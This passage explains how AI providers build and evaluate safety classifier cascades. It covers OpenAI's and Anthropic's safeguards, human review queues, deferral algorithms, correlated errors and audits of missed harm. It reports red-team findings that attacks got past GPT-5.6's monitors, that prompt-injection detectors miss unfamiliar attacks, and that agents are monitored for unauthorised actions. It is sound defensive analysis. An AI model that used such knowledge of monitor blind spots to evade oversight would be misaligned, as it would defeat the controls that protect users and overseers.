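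The closest figure to a false positive rate comes from a test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, which sent harmful and benign biology requests to the models with their safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra refused 4.7% of the benign requests, while Sol refused 1%. These figures include refusals by the models themselves, so they don't measure the cascade alone.

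Recall on a fixed set of cases is also weak evidence of how well a cascade handles attackers who adapt. In every round of testing, often within hours, the UK AI Security Institute found attacks on GPT-5.6 that worked across many cybersecurity requests. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block each reported attack, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private companies tested Astra and found no attacks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

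Anthropic's results look better than the institute's findings on GPT-5.6, but the two can't be compared directly. Anthropic's testers asked about weapons, while the institute's successful attacks concerned hacking. The institute could also see much more of the system it was attacking than Anthropic's testers could.

### After a flag

A flag from either company's second stage stops the answer. At OpenAI, the flag can also count against the user's account. Accounts that reach a certain level of risk may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Depending on the outcome, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted researchers, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that one person's misuse doesn't have to cut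 off everyone else.

At least in biology, OpenAI doesn't treat a single miss as a disaster, because it assumes that an attacker would need repeated help over many steps. A system that catches most attempts would therefore soon interrupt the work or flag the account. If a system caught 80% of attempts independently, an attacker would get through five in a row only 0.03% of the time. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who finds a method that works reliably, because the attempts are then no longer independent. This is why both companies' testing concentrates on attacks that work across many requests.

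Account history should also affect the thresholds. Suppose that exchanges from previously flagged accounts have 30 times the usual odds of being harmful, but otherwise look like everyone else's. The lower threshold in the running example should then fall for those accounts from 0.00033 to about 0.00001, as it would if the base rate rose. OpenAI does something similar with Astra, which refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. It refuses a narrower range from vetted users, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

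### Escalating by topic or by suspicion

Anthropic's first-stage probe escalates exchanges that seem harmful, while OpenAI's first-tier topic classifiers escalate exchanges about a sensitive subject. A student's question about how viruses replicate should therefore trigger escalation at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

Escalating every exchange on a topic is worthwhile if harm is common enough within that topic. Suppose one exchange in ten thousand is a request for help with a biological weapon, and 5% of traffic is about biology. Then 0.2% of the biology exchanges are harmful. With the costs in the running example, escalation is worthwhile when more than about 0.033% of exchanges are harmful, so the operator should escalate everything on the topic. Now suppose that 30% of a coding assistant's traffic touches on security, and one exchange in ten thousand is a request for help with an attack.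 Then only 0.033% of the security exchanges are harmful, so escalating all of them is barely worthwhile.

A topic gate is also hard to tune when the second stage can't handle all the biology traffic. Raising the gate's threshold drops the exchanges that are least clearly about biology, which aren't necessarily the least harmful. A suspicion score is meant to rank more dangerous exchanges higher, so the operator can adjust its threshold to suit almost any second-stage capacity.

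In return, a topic gate simplifies the first stage, because it is usually easier to decide whether a text is about biology than whether it would help someone build a weapon. A text's topic also stays the same when the operator changes which kinds of help it allows. If OpenAI forbids some kind of laboratory advice, the topic classifier already escalates it, so only the second tier needs new instructions. A suspicion gate that learned the old policy might keep letting such advice through until its developers retrained it or lowered its threshold.

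The two gates also miss different attacks. A plausible excuse, such as claiming to be a safety inspector, might make a request look less suspicious but wouldn't change its subject. An attack that disguises the subject could get past either gate. Classifiers that read activations may do better against such attacks, because the main model usually has to identify a request's subject to answer it.

The designs overlap in practice. The classifiers that pause GPT-5.6's answers respond to signs of harm, so OpenAI escalates by suspicion as well as by topic. Anthropic's probe only has to detect one family of weapons, so it probably relies partly on subject matter. That would explain why it flags harmless science more often.

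OpenAI also monitors its AI agents for unauthorised actions, such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep, which can happen during any task, whatever its topic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a cascade that OpenAI set out for this purpose in October 2026. Activation probes screen the agents' activity, an AI reviewer reads what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer finds suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag.

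The most sensitive internal activity, including the largest training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The outlet attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag most of that activity anyway. In that case the probes would save the reviewer almost no work, and skipping them removes one chance to miss something.

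## When should a case go to a human reviewer?

Human reviewers can use context that a classifier lacks, but an operator can't add reviewers as easily as computing power. Hiring and training take months, so the number of reviews per day is roughly fixed. Cases may wait hours or days for review, and reviewers disagree with each other and make mistakes.

Human review is usually too slow for a chatbot to hold back an answer until a person has read the exchange. For chatbots, review mostly affects what happens to the account afterwards, as it does at OpenAI. Most research on human review is about social media, where moderators can still remove a post after it has gone up.

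A human review also costs more than a call to a model. If the cost of a check in the running example rises from 0.01 to 0.3 and the second stage's error rates stay the same, the range of scores the operator should escalate narrows from 0.00033–0.088 to 0.0036–0.062. But a fixed price per review doesn't account for the limit on how many cases a team can review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) calculates this limit from the number of moderators, their speed and their working hours, then allocates that many of the highest-ranked tweets to them. If a review takes five minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, seven reviewers can handle about 500 cases a day.

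### 500 reviews and 800 escalations a day

Suppose the gate sends this team 800 cases a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the formula for the backlog:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

$Q_t$ is the work waiting at the start of day $t$, $A_t$ is the work that arrives that day, and $K$ is the team's capacity. The backlog here grows by 300 cases a day, so after ten days it is 3,000 cases, and a new case waits six days if reviewers work in order of arrival. After thirty days the wait is eighteen days.

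If a post gets nearly all its views in its first three days, review becomes almost useless much sooner. The wait reaches three days on the fifth day. From then on, the team still completes 500 reviews a day, but each post has already had nearly all its views by the time it is reviewed.

If reviewers can check only 500 of 800 cases a day, it is better to choose the ones the first stage is most likely to have got wrong. Reviewing the newest cases first would keep the reviews timely, but it would leave 300 unreviewed because of when they arrived. Suppose the first stage is wrong on 40% of the 200 most doubtful cases, 20% of the next 300 and 5% of the last 300, which makes 155 errors a day. Reviewers who never make mistakes would correct 140 of these by checking the 500 most doubtful cases, but only about 97 by checking 500 at random.

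The operator should therefore make the escalation criterion stricter until about 500 cases a day qualify, or slightly fewer. If the gate escalates an average of 500 a day, the team has no spare capacity to clear the backlog from a busy day, whereas at 450 a day it can clear a backlog of 600 cases in twelve days.

### Uncertain comments or toxic ones?

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a way to measure how well a classifier and its moderators perform together. If moderators review a share $\alpha$ of all comments and are always right, they raise accuracy by $\alpha \times \text{RE}$, where RE (review efficiency) is the share of reviewed comments that the model misclassified. This is Rafe and Das's identity with a perfect second stage. In the queue example, review efficiency is 28% if the team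 checks the 500 most doubtful cases. If the service handles 100,000 cases a day, those reviews raise its accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points.

Because accuracy is misleading when toxic comments are rare, Kivlichan and colleagues preferred a measure based on AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The moderators correct the same set of comments at every threshold, and the classifier decides the rest.

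One study compared two ways of choosing which comments human moderators review: sending those with the highest toxicity scores, which was common practice, or sending the most uncertain ones. The most uncertain comments are those with the highest value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the comment is toxic. The classifiers were trained on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites, with moderators reviewing between 0.1% and 20% of comments. All the classifiers were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, so their performance scores are only of historical interest.

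Reviewing the comments the classifier was uncertain about raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, but combined AUROC rose by only about 0.01 and the area under the precision-recall curve by about 0.05. The combined gains are smaller because moderators see few of the comments. If they review 1% of them, an extra 30 points of review efficiency adds 0.3 points of accuracy. On the Wikipedia comments, though, switching to uncertainty review improved AUROC more than any change of classifier did.

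With the standard training method and a review budget of about 2%, toxicity review found more errors per review than uncertainty review on the news comments, about 2.5% of which were toxic. This is likely because a small budget covers blatant comments that the classifier already labels correctly, while a larger one reaches the false alarms further down the list.

False alarms can also be common among the highest-scoring posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, an average of 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but not hateful. Human review of these high-scoring tweets is worthwhile if the platform would otherwise remove them automatically.

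The choice also depends on what the operator does without a review. Kivlichan and colleagues point out that if only a moderator may remove content, it could make sense to send a mixture of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments. If only uncertain comments were sent, a plainly toxic one might stay up because the classifier was confident about it. Uncertainty review also shares the entropy rule's weakness, because $p(1-p)$ is highest at a probability of 0.5.

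### When reviewers are wrong

Kivlichan and colleagues assume that moderators label every comment correctly. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption to keep reviewer error from obscuring the effects of the thresholds and the review budget.

If reviewers are wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases they see, the gain in accuracy falls from $\alpha \times \text{RE}$ to $\alpha \times (\text{RE} - \varepsilon)$. Review then makes accuracy worse wherever the first stage makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers. In the queue example, reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time would have this effect:

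| Cases per day | First-stage errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 200 most doubtful | 80 | 20 |
| 300 fairly doubtful | 60 | 30 |
| 300 least doubtful | 15 | 30 |

Reviewing the first two groups leaves 65 errors in all, including the 15 in the unreviewed group. Reviewing all 800 cases would leave 80. But these totals weight all errors equally. If the 15 errors in the last group were dangerous misses, it would still be worth correcting most of them, even if review added some false blocks.

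A flat 10% is also unrealistic, because the cases that confuse a classifier often confuse people too. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, cite one study in which annotators agreed only moderately on statements whose toxicity was mostly implicit, and another in which people with a strong tendency to put themselves down labelled significantly more messages as harmful. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 25% of uncertain comments and 5% of blatant ones, and the classifier is wrong on 40% and 10%. Reviewing an uncertain comment then improves expected accuracy by 15 points, compared with 40 if reviewers made no mistakes, and reviewing a blatant one improves it by 5 instead of 10. Uncertainty review is still better, but its advantage falls from 30 points to 10.

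Operators can reduce random mistakes by having two people review each case and a third decide when they disagree. If each reviewer independently makes errors 10% of the time, this lowers the error rate to 2.8%. But each case then takes 2.18 reviews on average, so the team can handle 229 cases a day instead of 500. In the queue example, this would leave about 76 errors, compared with 65 when one person reviews each case. Extra reviews also help little if all the reviewers misread the policy in the same way.

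Time pressure probably makes reviewers less accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping review time per period, whatever the number of submissions, to keep reviews from becoming a formality. This cap protects the quality of each review, but the backlog still grows unless fewer cases enter the queue.

### Letting the queue set the threshold

Traffic and staffing change from hour to hour, so a threshold that suits the team on Monday morning may overload it on Saturday night. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, designed an algorithm that takes the queue into account. It makes three decisions:

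- **Classify:** when a post arrives, keep it or remove it for now.
- **Admit:** decide whether to put it in the review queue.
- **Schedule:** when a reviewer is free, choose which waiting post to review.

The initial classification stays in force until a reviewer reverses it. Until then, a harmful post that the algorithm left up keeps doing harm, and a harmless post that it removed keeps losing legitimate views.

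The algorithm's only information about each post is its type, the features that a classifier can extract from it. Posts of the same type can differ in how harmful they are. For type $k$, let $r_k$ be the expected loss per period under the better of the two initial decisions, and let $\ell_k$ be the number of periods for which people view the post. The expected loss over the post's lifetime is $r_k\ell_k$ without a review, but if the post is sent for review, the platform bears the loss only until the reviewer gets to it.

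Lykouris and Weng use a simple case to show how a fixed threshold can fail. One post arrives per period, and a review takes two periods on average. All posts are of the same type, so a fixed threshold must admit either all of them to review or none. If it admits none, every post incurs its full loss. If it admits them all, the queue grows until every review comes after people have stopped viewing the post, and the long-run loss is just as high, even though the reviewers have time for half the posts.

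Their algorithm, called BACID, admits a post only if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k$$

where $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The longer the queue, the more a review must be worth for the post to get in. The queue thus acts like the price $k$ in the threshold formulas, rising when reviewers are busy and falling when they are free. When a reviewer is free, BACID picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

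The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between leaving posts unreviewed and making them wait. Lykouris and Weng set it to $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime. In the simple case, if posts last 100 periods and $r_k$ is 1, then $\beta$ is 0.1 and BACID admits posts while no more than ten are waiting. About half the posts get a review, after waiting roughly 22 periods. The average loss per post is about 61, compared with 100 for either fixed threshold and 50 if reviews involved no waiting.

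BACID also differs from a rule that escalates borderline cases. Suppose posts of one type have a harm of +1 or −1 with equal probability, where negative harm means the post is valuable. Their average harm is 0, exactly on the borderline, and $r_k$ is 0.5. Posts of another type have a harm of +4 with a probability of 60% and −3.5 otherwise. Their average harm of +1 is further from the borderline, but $r_k$ is 1.4, so reviewing one of them is worth nearly three times as much.

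Lykouris and Weng prove that BACID's average loss exceeds an idealised benchmark by at most a constant times $w\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}} + K$, where $K$ is the number of post types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest post lifetime. The benchmark is calculated with full information about future traffic and staffing, and it assumes reviews cause no delay as long as they fit the team's capacity within time windows of at most $w$ periods. For a fixed window and a small number of types, making posts last 100 times as long raises this limit only about tenfold. They also show that no deterministic policy whose rule stays fixed over time can avoid a gap that grows with the square root of the lifetime. For settings with many types, a variant of BACID groups types that take a similar time to review, which makes the limit independent of the number of types.

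The guarantee holds even when traffic and staffing change unpredictably, but it assumes that reviewers always see a post's true harm and that the post does the same harm in every period of a known lifetime. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) studies the more realistic case where harm depends on future views that the platform can't predict. In that case, a post that suddenly goes viral should move up the queue.

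Reviewers may not follow the algorithm's schedule. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators. Some treat the queue as a daily checklist, while others use it to look for patterns across their community. Moderators also often have trouble coordinating reviews.

### The first stage can't learn from what it passes

Operators often retrain a classifier on reviewers' decisions, but reviewers label only the cases that reach them. In the first section's worked example, the first stage passes 50 of 1,000 harmful exchanges. Reviewers never see these 50, so a new version trained on the reviewed cases learns nothing from them. Treating all unreviewed traffic as harmless would be worse, because the 50 would become training examples of safe exchanges.

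Lykouris and Weng show that this can happen even to an algorithm designed to learn. When BACID doesn't know how harmful each type is, a standard remedy is optimism, which means assuming that a review is worth as much as the data plausibly allow. This makes the algorithm more likely to admit unfamiliar types for review.

In their example, half of all text posts are harmful, and the algorithm starts with this information. It has no information about videos, 95% of which are harmful. Text posts stay relevant 96 times as long as videos, so with a probability close to 1, their queue is always longer and reviewers never get a video. The algorithm's estimate of the average harm of videos stays at zero, so it keeps them all.

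Optimism fails here because it counts only the benefit to the post under review, whereas a label for one video would also improve decisions about later ones. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for posts whose labels would be informative. A post qualifies if the data leave real doubt about whether its type is harmful on average. The second queue holds at most one post at a time and has priority over the main one. The number of posts added to it grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so it takes a shrinking share of the reviewers' capacity.

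The second queue covers only types of request for which the algorithm's estimates are uncertain. Reviewers have already labelled ordinary programming questions harmless thousands of times, so if attackers disguise their requests as such questions, the requests won't enter this queue. Finding them requires auditing traffic that the classifiers passed.

### Predicting a language model's mistakes

A moderation model gives several signs that it may be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, combine them to decide which of its verdicts a person should check. They ask a language model whether content belongs to a category such as hate or violence, and have it answer with one of four numbers, for "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". They then compute three groups of features:

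- **Token probabilities:** the entropy of the most likely answers, the probability of the top answer, and its lead over the second.
- **Stated confidence:** a number from 0 to 100 and a band from "very low" to "very high".
- **Reason for doubt:** whether the model chose either of the two "inconclusive" answers.

They also tried features from written reasoning, but left them out of the results because reasoning made the model overconfident.

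A second, much simpler model (the meta-model) takes these features and predicts whether the verdict is correct. It uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, and a calibration step turns its output into a probability. If that probability is below a threshold, the verdict goes to a reviewer. Unlike SafeRoute's gate, which learned where the second stage would do better than the first, the meta-model learns only where the first stage is wrong. That is enough if reviewers are always right.

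The first dataset has 1,680 English texts from OpenAI, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The second has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death and conflict, drugs and alcohol, and children's content. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of the meta-model and the best single token-probability measure for predicting mistakes.

| Moderation model | Texts: best single measure | Texts: meta-model | Videos: best single measure | Videos: meta-model |
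|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.6 | 93.5 | 84.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.1 | 91.7 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.8 | 86.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 85.7 | 89.8 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.2 | 87.6 | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0 | 92.1 | 74.3 | 73.8 |

The meta-model was better for all seven models on texts, though only barely for GPT-4o. On videos it was better for three of nine models. The table leaves out two of those nine because they have no results on texts. Each video test set contained only 45 mistakes, so the smaller differences on videos mean little.

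### Does the better prediction save money?

Bachar and colleagues also report large savings. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the meta-model cut the expected cost from $132 to $38 compared with the best single measure, and the number of escalations from 331 to 148. Their cost function is

$$C = c_{\text{mis}}\,E_{\text{trusted}} + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{mis}})\,E_{\text{caught}} + c_{\text{rev}}\,N$$

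Here $c_{\text{mis}}$ is the cost of an error, estimated from lost customers, and $c_{\text{rev}}$ is the cost of a review, set at about $0.64\,c_{\text{mis}}$. $E_{\text{trusted}}$ is the number of errors the gate accepts, $E_{\text{caught}}$ is the number of errors it escalates, and $N$ is the number of correct verdicts it escalates.

This formula credits each caught error twice. Catching an error already removes it from the first term, and the second term then subtracts its cost again. The total bill is simply the cost of the remaining errors plus the cost of all the reviews. The F1 scores in the paper make it possible to work out how many errors each gate caught, and so to estimate that bill:

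| | Trust every verdict | Best single measure | Meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated, of about 900 | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught, of 150 | 0 | about 117 | about 105 |
| Reported cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Cost with each error counted once | $127 | about $207 | about $118 |

The meta-model is still much better than the single measure, since 71% of the cases it escalated were errors, compared with 35% for the single measure. But it saves only about 7% compared with using no reviewers. The reported dollar figures are also consistent with a slightly higher review price than the stated ratio implies, and at that price the saving disappears.

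Review is too expensive in this example because its cost exceeds the limit under Chow's rule, which is half the cost of an error. If every verdict were a plain yes or no, reversing the model's verdict on the 148 escalated cases without human review would correct 105 errors and create 43, for a total cost of about $75.

Whether a case is worth sending to a human reviewer depends partly on the price of a review. If an error cost 100 times as much as a review, as it might for a dangerous request, it would be worth escalating any verdict with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Bachar and colleagues say that changing this price doesn't alter the ranking of the methods, but their sensitivity table can't be right. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the relative cost falls from 78 to 38 as reviews get more expensive, then rises to 178, whereas under their formula it can only rise.

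### Missing evidence and gaps in the policy

The two "inconclusive" answers call for different actions. In the first, the policy is clear but the facts are not. For example, a video's transcript may be missing, or a blurred frame may show either a real gun or a toy. Bachar and colleagues would send these cases to senior reviewers, which can help only if the reviewers get more information than the model had, such as the full video or the account's history.

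In the second kind, the facts are clear but the rules don't settle the case. For example, a post may advertise a drug that is legal in one country and banned in another, under a policy that mentions only "illegal drugs". If such posts go into the ordinary queue, reviewers have to invent their own rules, which will differ. Bachar and colleagues would use these cases to update the guidelines or retrain the model. If 100 of the 800 daily escalations in the queue example depended on the same missing rule, one policy decision could remove them and cut the daily growth of the backlog from 300 cases to 200.

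Removing the two indicators from the meta-model raised costs, most visibly for two of the Gemini models, so the indicators help predict mistakes. That doesn't establish that the model gives the right reason when it labels a case inconclusive. To test this, experts could label a sample of inconclusive cases as missing evidence or a policy gap and compare their labels with the model's.

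## Which harmful cases get through, and how can they be counted?

A cascade with a one-sided gate catches a harmful case only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then flags it. Overall recall is therefore a product:

$$R = R_1 \times R_2$$

$R_1$ is the share of harmful cases that the first stage escalates, and $R_2$ is the share of those cases that the second stage flags. Their product is the share of all harmful cases that the cascade flags. In the worked example with a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, it is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

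Overall recall can never exceed $R_1$, so no improvement to the second stage can recover the 50 harmful exchanges in passed traffic.

As with false blocks, the operator has to measure $R_2$ on cases that the first stage really escalated.

### Three kinds of miss

The 145 misses in the example have different causes, and the share due to each depends on how much the two stages' mistakes overlap. The table compares two possibilities. In both, the first stage escalates 950 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the second stage would flag 900 if it checked all 1,000. In the last column, the second stage would miss 40 of the 50 exchanges that the first stage passes.

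| Which stage is wrong | Remedy | Misses if errors are independent | Misses if 40 are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | Lower the threshold | 45 | 10 |
| Both | A differently built second stage | 5 | 40 |
| Only the second | Human review | 95 | 60 |
| Total | | 145 | 110 |

Lowering the threshold helps when only the first stage misses a harmful case, because the second stage will catch the case if it is escalated. If both stages miss it, a lower threshold only adds a second check that also clears the case. The operator then needs a second stage that makes different mistakes, and still has to lower the threshold so that the case reaches the new model.

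Human review works well for hard cases that the first stage escalates and the second stage wrongly clears. If the two stages' errors are independent, the second stage clears about 48,650 exchanges, of which 95 are harmful. Reviewers can't read all the cleared exchanges, but they can start with those that scored just below the second stage's threshold.

Some harmful prompts get through because the classifiers lack context. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small guard model that checks each prompt separately. The "unsafe" prompts it missed included fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled using the whole conversation. If both stages of a cascade see only the latest message, they will both miss such a case, however good they are. The operator has to give at least one stage the whole conversation, and the first stage still has to escalate the case.

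### Confident scores on unfamiliar inputs

A gate that escalates low-confidence cases works only if the first stage has low confidence when it is wrong. LightGBM did not have low confidence when it misclassified unfamiliar jailbreaks. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that small guard models scored replies with the same meaning but different wording less consistently than large ones did. This matters for cascades because the first stage is usually the small model.

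Expected calibration error may not reveal confident mistakes. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same average calibration error, 12.7% and 12.6%. But Llama Guard 4's log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was more than three times as high (1.69 against 0.50). Llama Guard 4 must therefore have given some wrong verdicts with near-total confidence. These figures combine misses and false positives, so they don't show how many mistakes would have let harmful content through.

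Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how recall changes on unfamiliar data. They trained several detectors to recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. One detector, the text encoder RoBERTa, caught 96% of attacks from familiar sources but only 58% from new ones, at a 5% false positive rate. If it were the first stage of a cascade whose second stage caught 90% of escalated harm, overall recall would be 86% on familiar attacks and 52% on new ones.

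Lowering the threshold would catch few of the missed attacks. On the new sources, RoBERTa's recall was 44% at a 1% false positive rate, 58% at 5% and 63% at 10%. Going from 5% to 10% would double the number of harmless cases the second stage has to check, and raise first-stage recall by less than five percentage points. Recalibration wouldn't help either, because the detector ranks the remaining 37% of attacks below the top-scoring 10% of harmless prompts, and recalibrating the scores wouldn't change that order.

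The size of the drop may not carry over to commercial guards, because Akinrele and Gowda trained on only 694 prompts. The familiar test set also had just 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% false positive rate there means two were wrongly flagged. But the performance of an off-the-shelf scanner from the security toolkit LLM Guard also varied widely between test sets. At a 5% false positive rate, it beat the other leading detectors on a standard set of prompt injections but caught only 0.3% of attacks in a set whose harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words.

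These tests used fixed sets of attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### When both stages make the same mistake

In the last column of the table of misses, both stages miss 4% of harmful cases, so running both on all traffic and blocking whatever either one flags would catch 96%. Assuming that the stages err independently would give an estimate of 99.5%, because both would then miss only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmful cases. That assumption makes the estimate too high whenever the two checks tend to miss the same cases, as happened with OpenAI's prompt and response checks for cyberattacks.

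Overlap between the stages' errors has the opposite effect on a one-sided gate, which blocks only what both stages flag. If each stage's recall stays the same, more overlap means fewer total misses, so the table shows 110 misses with shared errors and 145 without. But shared errors are harder to fix and, as described below, harder to find.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. The figure was 97% for two related Llama models and 99.9% for one pair from different companies with no publicly known connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing the second stage with a better model may not make its remaining mistakes more independent of the first stage's.

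*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors only partly explain the gap, because most of the voters were also weaker than the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 models guessing at random would do equally well if each question had four options.

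Neither study shows how much two guard models' errors overlap. With only two labels, two guards that are both wrong always give the same answer, so their agreement on those cases is uninformative. The useful comparison is between the second stage's miss rate on all harmful cases and its miss rate on those the first stage misses, which are 10% and 80% in the table's last column. An operator can estimate both rates by running the two stages on every harmful case in a labelled benchmark.

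A second stage that uses different information from the first should share fewer of its errors, as Anthropic found with its probe and text classifier. A different scoring method, such as LLaDA-Guard's, may also help, but an operator would first want to know whether it misses different cases than the first stage does.

### Auditing passed traffic at random

To measure first-stage recall on live traffic, an operator needs to know how many harmful cases the first stage passed. These cases never reach the second stage or the human reviewers. The direct way to estimate their number is to have people label a random sample of passed cases.

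In the example, 950,000 exchanges pass and 50 of them are harmful, or one in 19,000. A random audit of 10,000 exchanges will find 0.5 harmful ones on average, and 59% of the time it will find none. An audit that finds none is still compatible with a fair amount of harm. If $q$ is the harmful share of passed traffic, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ labels is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

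$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 10,000 labels, the upper limit is 0.03%, or 285 harmful exchanges in the passed traffic. First-stage recall could then be as low as 950/(950 + 285) = 77%, and the cascade's overall recall as low as 69%. The audit can't distinguish these figures from the true values of 95% and 85.5%, or from a first stage that never misses.

If the audit finds one harmful exchange, the estimate for all passed traffic is 95, nearly twice the true number. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes the same difficulty in counting rare false positives. A sample large enough to contain one error on average will often contain none, which gives an estimate of zero. About 26% of the time it will contain two or more, which gives an estimate at least twice the true value.

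Reviewers would have to label 190,000 cases to expect to find ten harmful ones that the first stage missed. The seven-person team from the previous section, which handles about 500 cases a day, would need 380 days. If the team found ten, the estimated first-stage recall would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97.5%.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates how many labels a random audit needs to estimate the harmful share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. The audit needs about 9,500 labels if one case in a hundred is harmful and 96,000 if one in a thousand is. By the same formula, adjusted for the limited amount of traffic, the example would need about 625,000 labels, or two thirds of everything that passed. An operator seldom needs that much precision, because when misses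 are few compared with catches, an error in counting them has little effect on estimated first-stage recall. An error of 20% in the 50 misses changes the estimate by only about one percentage point.

Measuring second-stage recall takes much less labelling. If errors are independent, about one in 512 of the exchanges that the second stage clears is harmful, so people would need to label about 5,100 of them to find ten harmful ones.

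### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If the first stage ranks cases reasonably well, most of the harm it passes should have scored just below the threshold. The operator can therefore divide passed traffic into groups by score, called strata, and label a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Reweighting then corrects for the uneven sampling:

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_h N_h \times \frac{\text{harmful cases found in } h}{\text{cases labelled in } h}$$

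where $N_h$ is the number of passed cases in stratum $h$. Wei and colleagues point out that this estimate is unbiased even if the classifier that defines the strata is poor. A bad classifier only makes the audit less efficient. People still have to assign the labels, because a classifier's own errors would bias the count.

Suppose the highest-scoring 5% of passed exchanges (47,500) contain 35 of the 50 harmful ones, and the other 902,500 contain 15. The table compares several ways of allocating labels. The last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true number of 50.

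| Labels in total | Near the threshold | Elsewhere | Expected finds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, at random | 500 | 9,500 | 0.5 | 69 |
| 10,000, best split | 2,600 | 7,400 | 2 | 49 |
| 10,000, mostly near the threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 6.6 | 117 |
| 190,000, at random | 9,500 | 180,500 | 10 | 14 |
| 99,000, best split | 26,000 | 73,000 | 20 | 14 |

The best split gives each stratum labels in proportion to $\sqrt{N_h k_h}$, where $k_h$ is the number of harmful cases in it. This halves the number of labels needed for a given precision. Putting nearly all the labels near the threshold finds the most harmful cases but gives the worst estimate of recall, because each harmful case found elsewhere would then count as about 900 in the estimate. An operator who wants examples for retraining might still choose that split.

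Tests on real data show similar savings. Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks remained visible in six Reddit communities, labelling 50 comments in each of eight strata. Stratifying required 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling, even though they defined the strata with a classifier trained on a different community. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), where the true recall was 95%, stratifying reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

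Personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of those Reddit comments, hundreds of times the share of harm in the example's passed traffic. To choose the split, Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum to see where the harmful cases are. But with one harmful exchange in 19,000, a pilot of 50 labels per stratum would almost certainly find none. The operator would have to guess the split from the scores of known attacks, and a wrong guess would waste labels.

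Importance sampling gives each case its own chance of selection, based on how likely it is to be an error. Selecting only the errors would be ideal, but would require knowing the labels in advance. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines importance sampling with stratification, using the strata to protect against badly calibrated scores. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that very few methods are designed for rare categories and very small labelling budgets.

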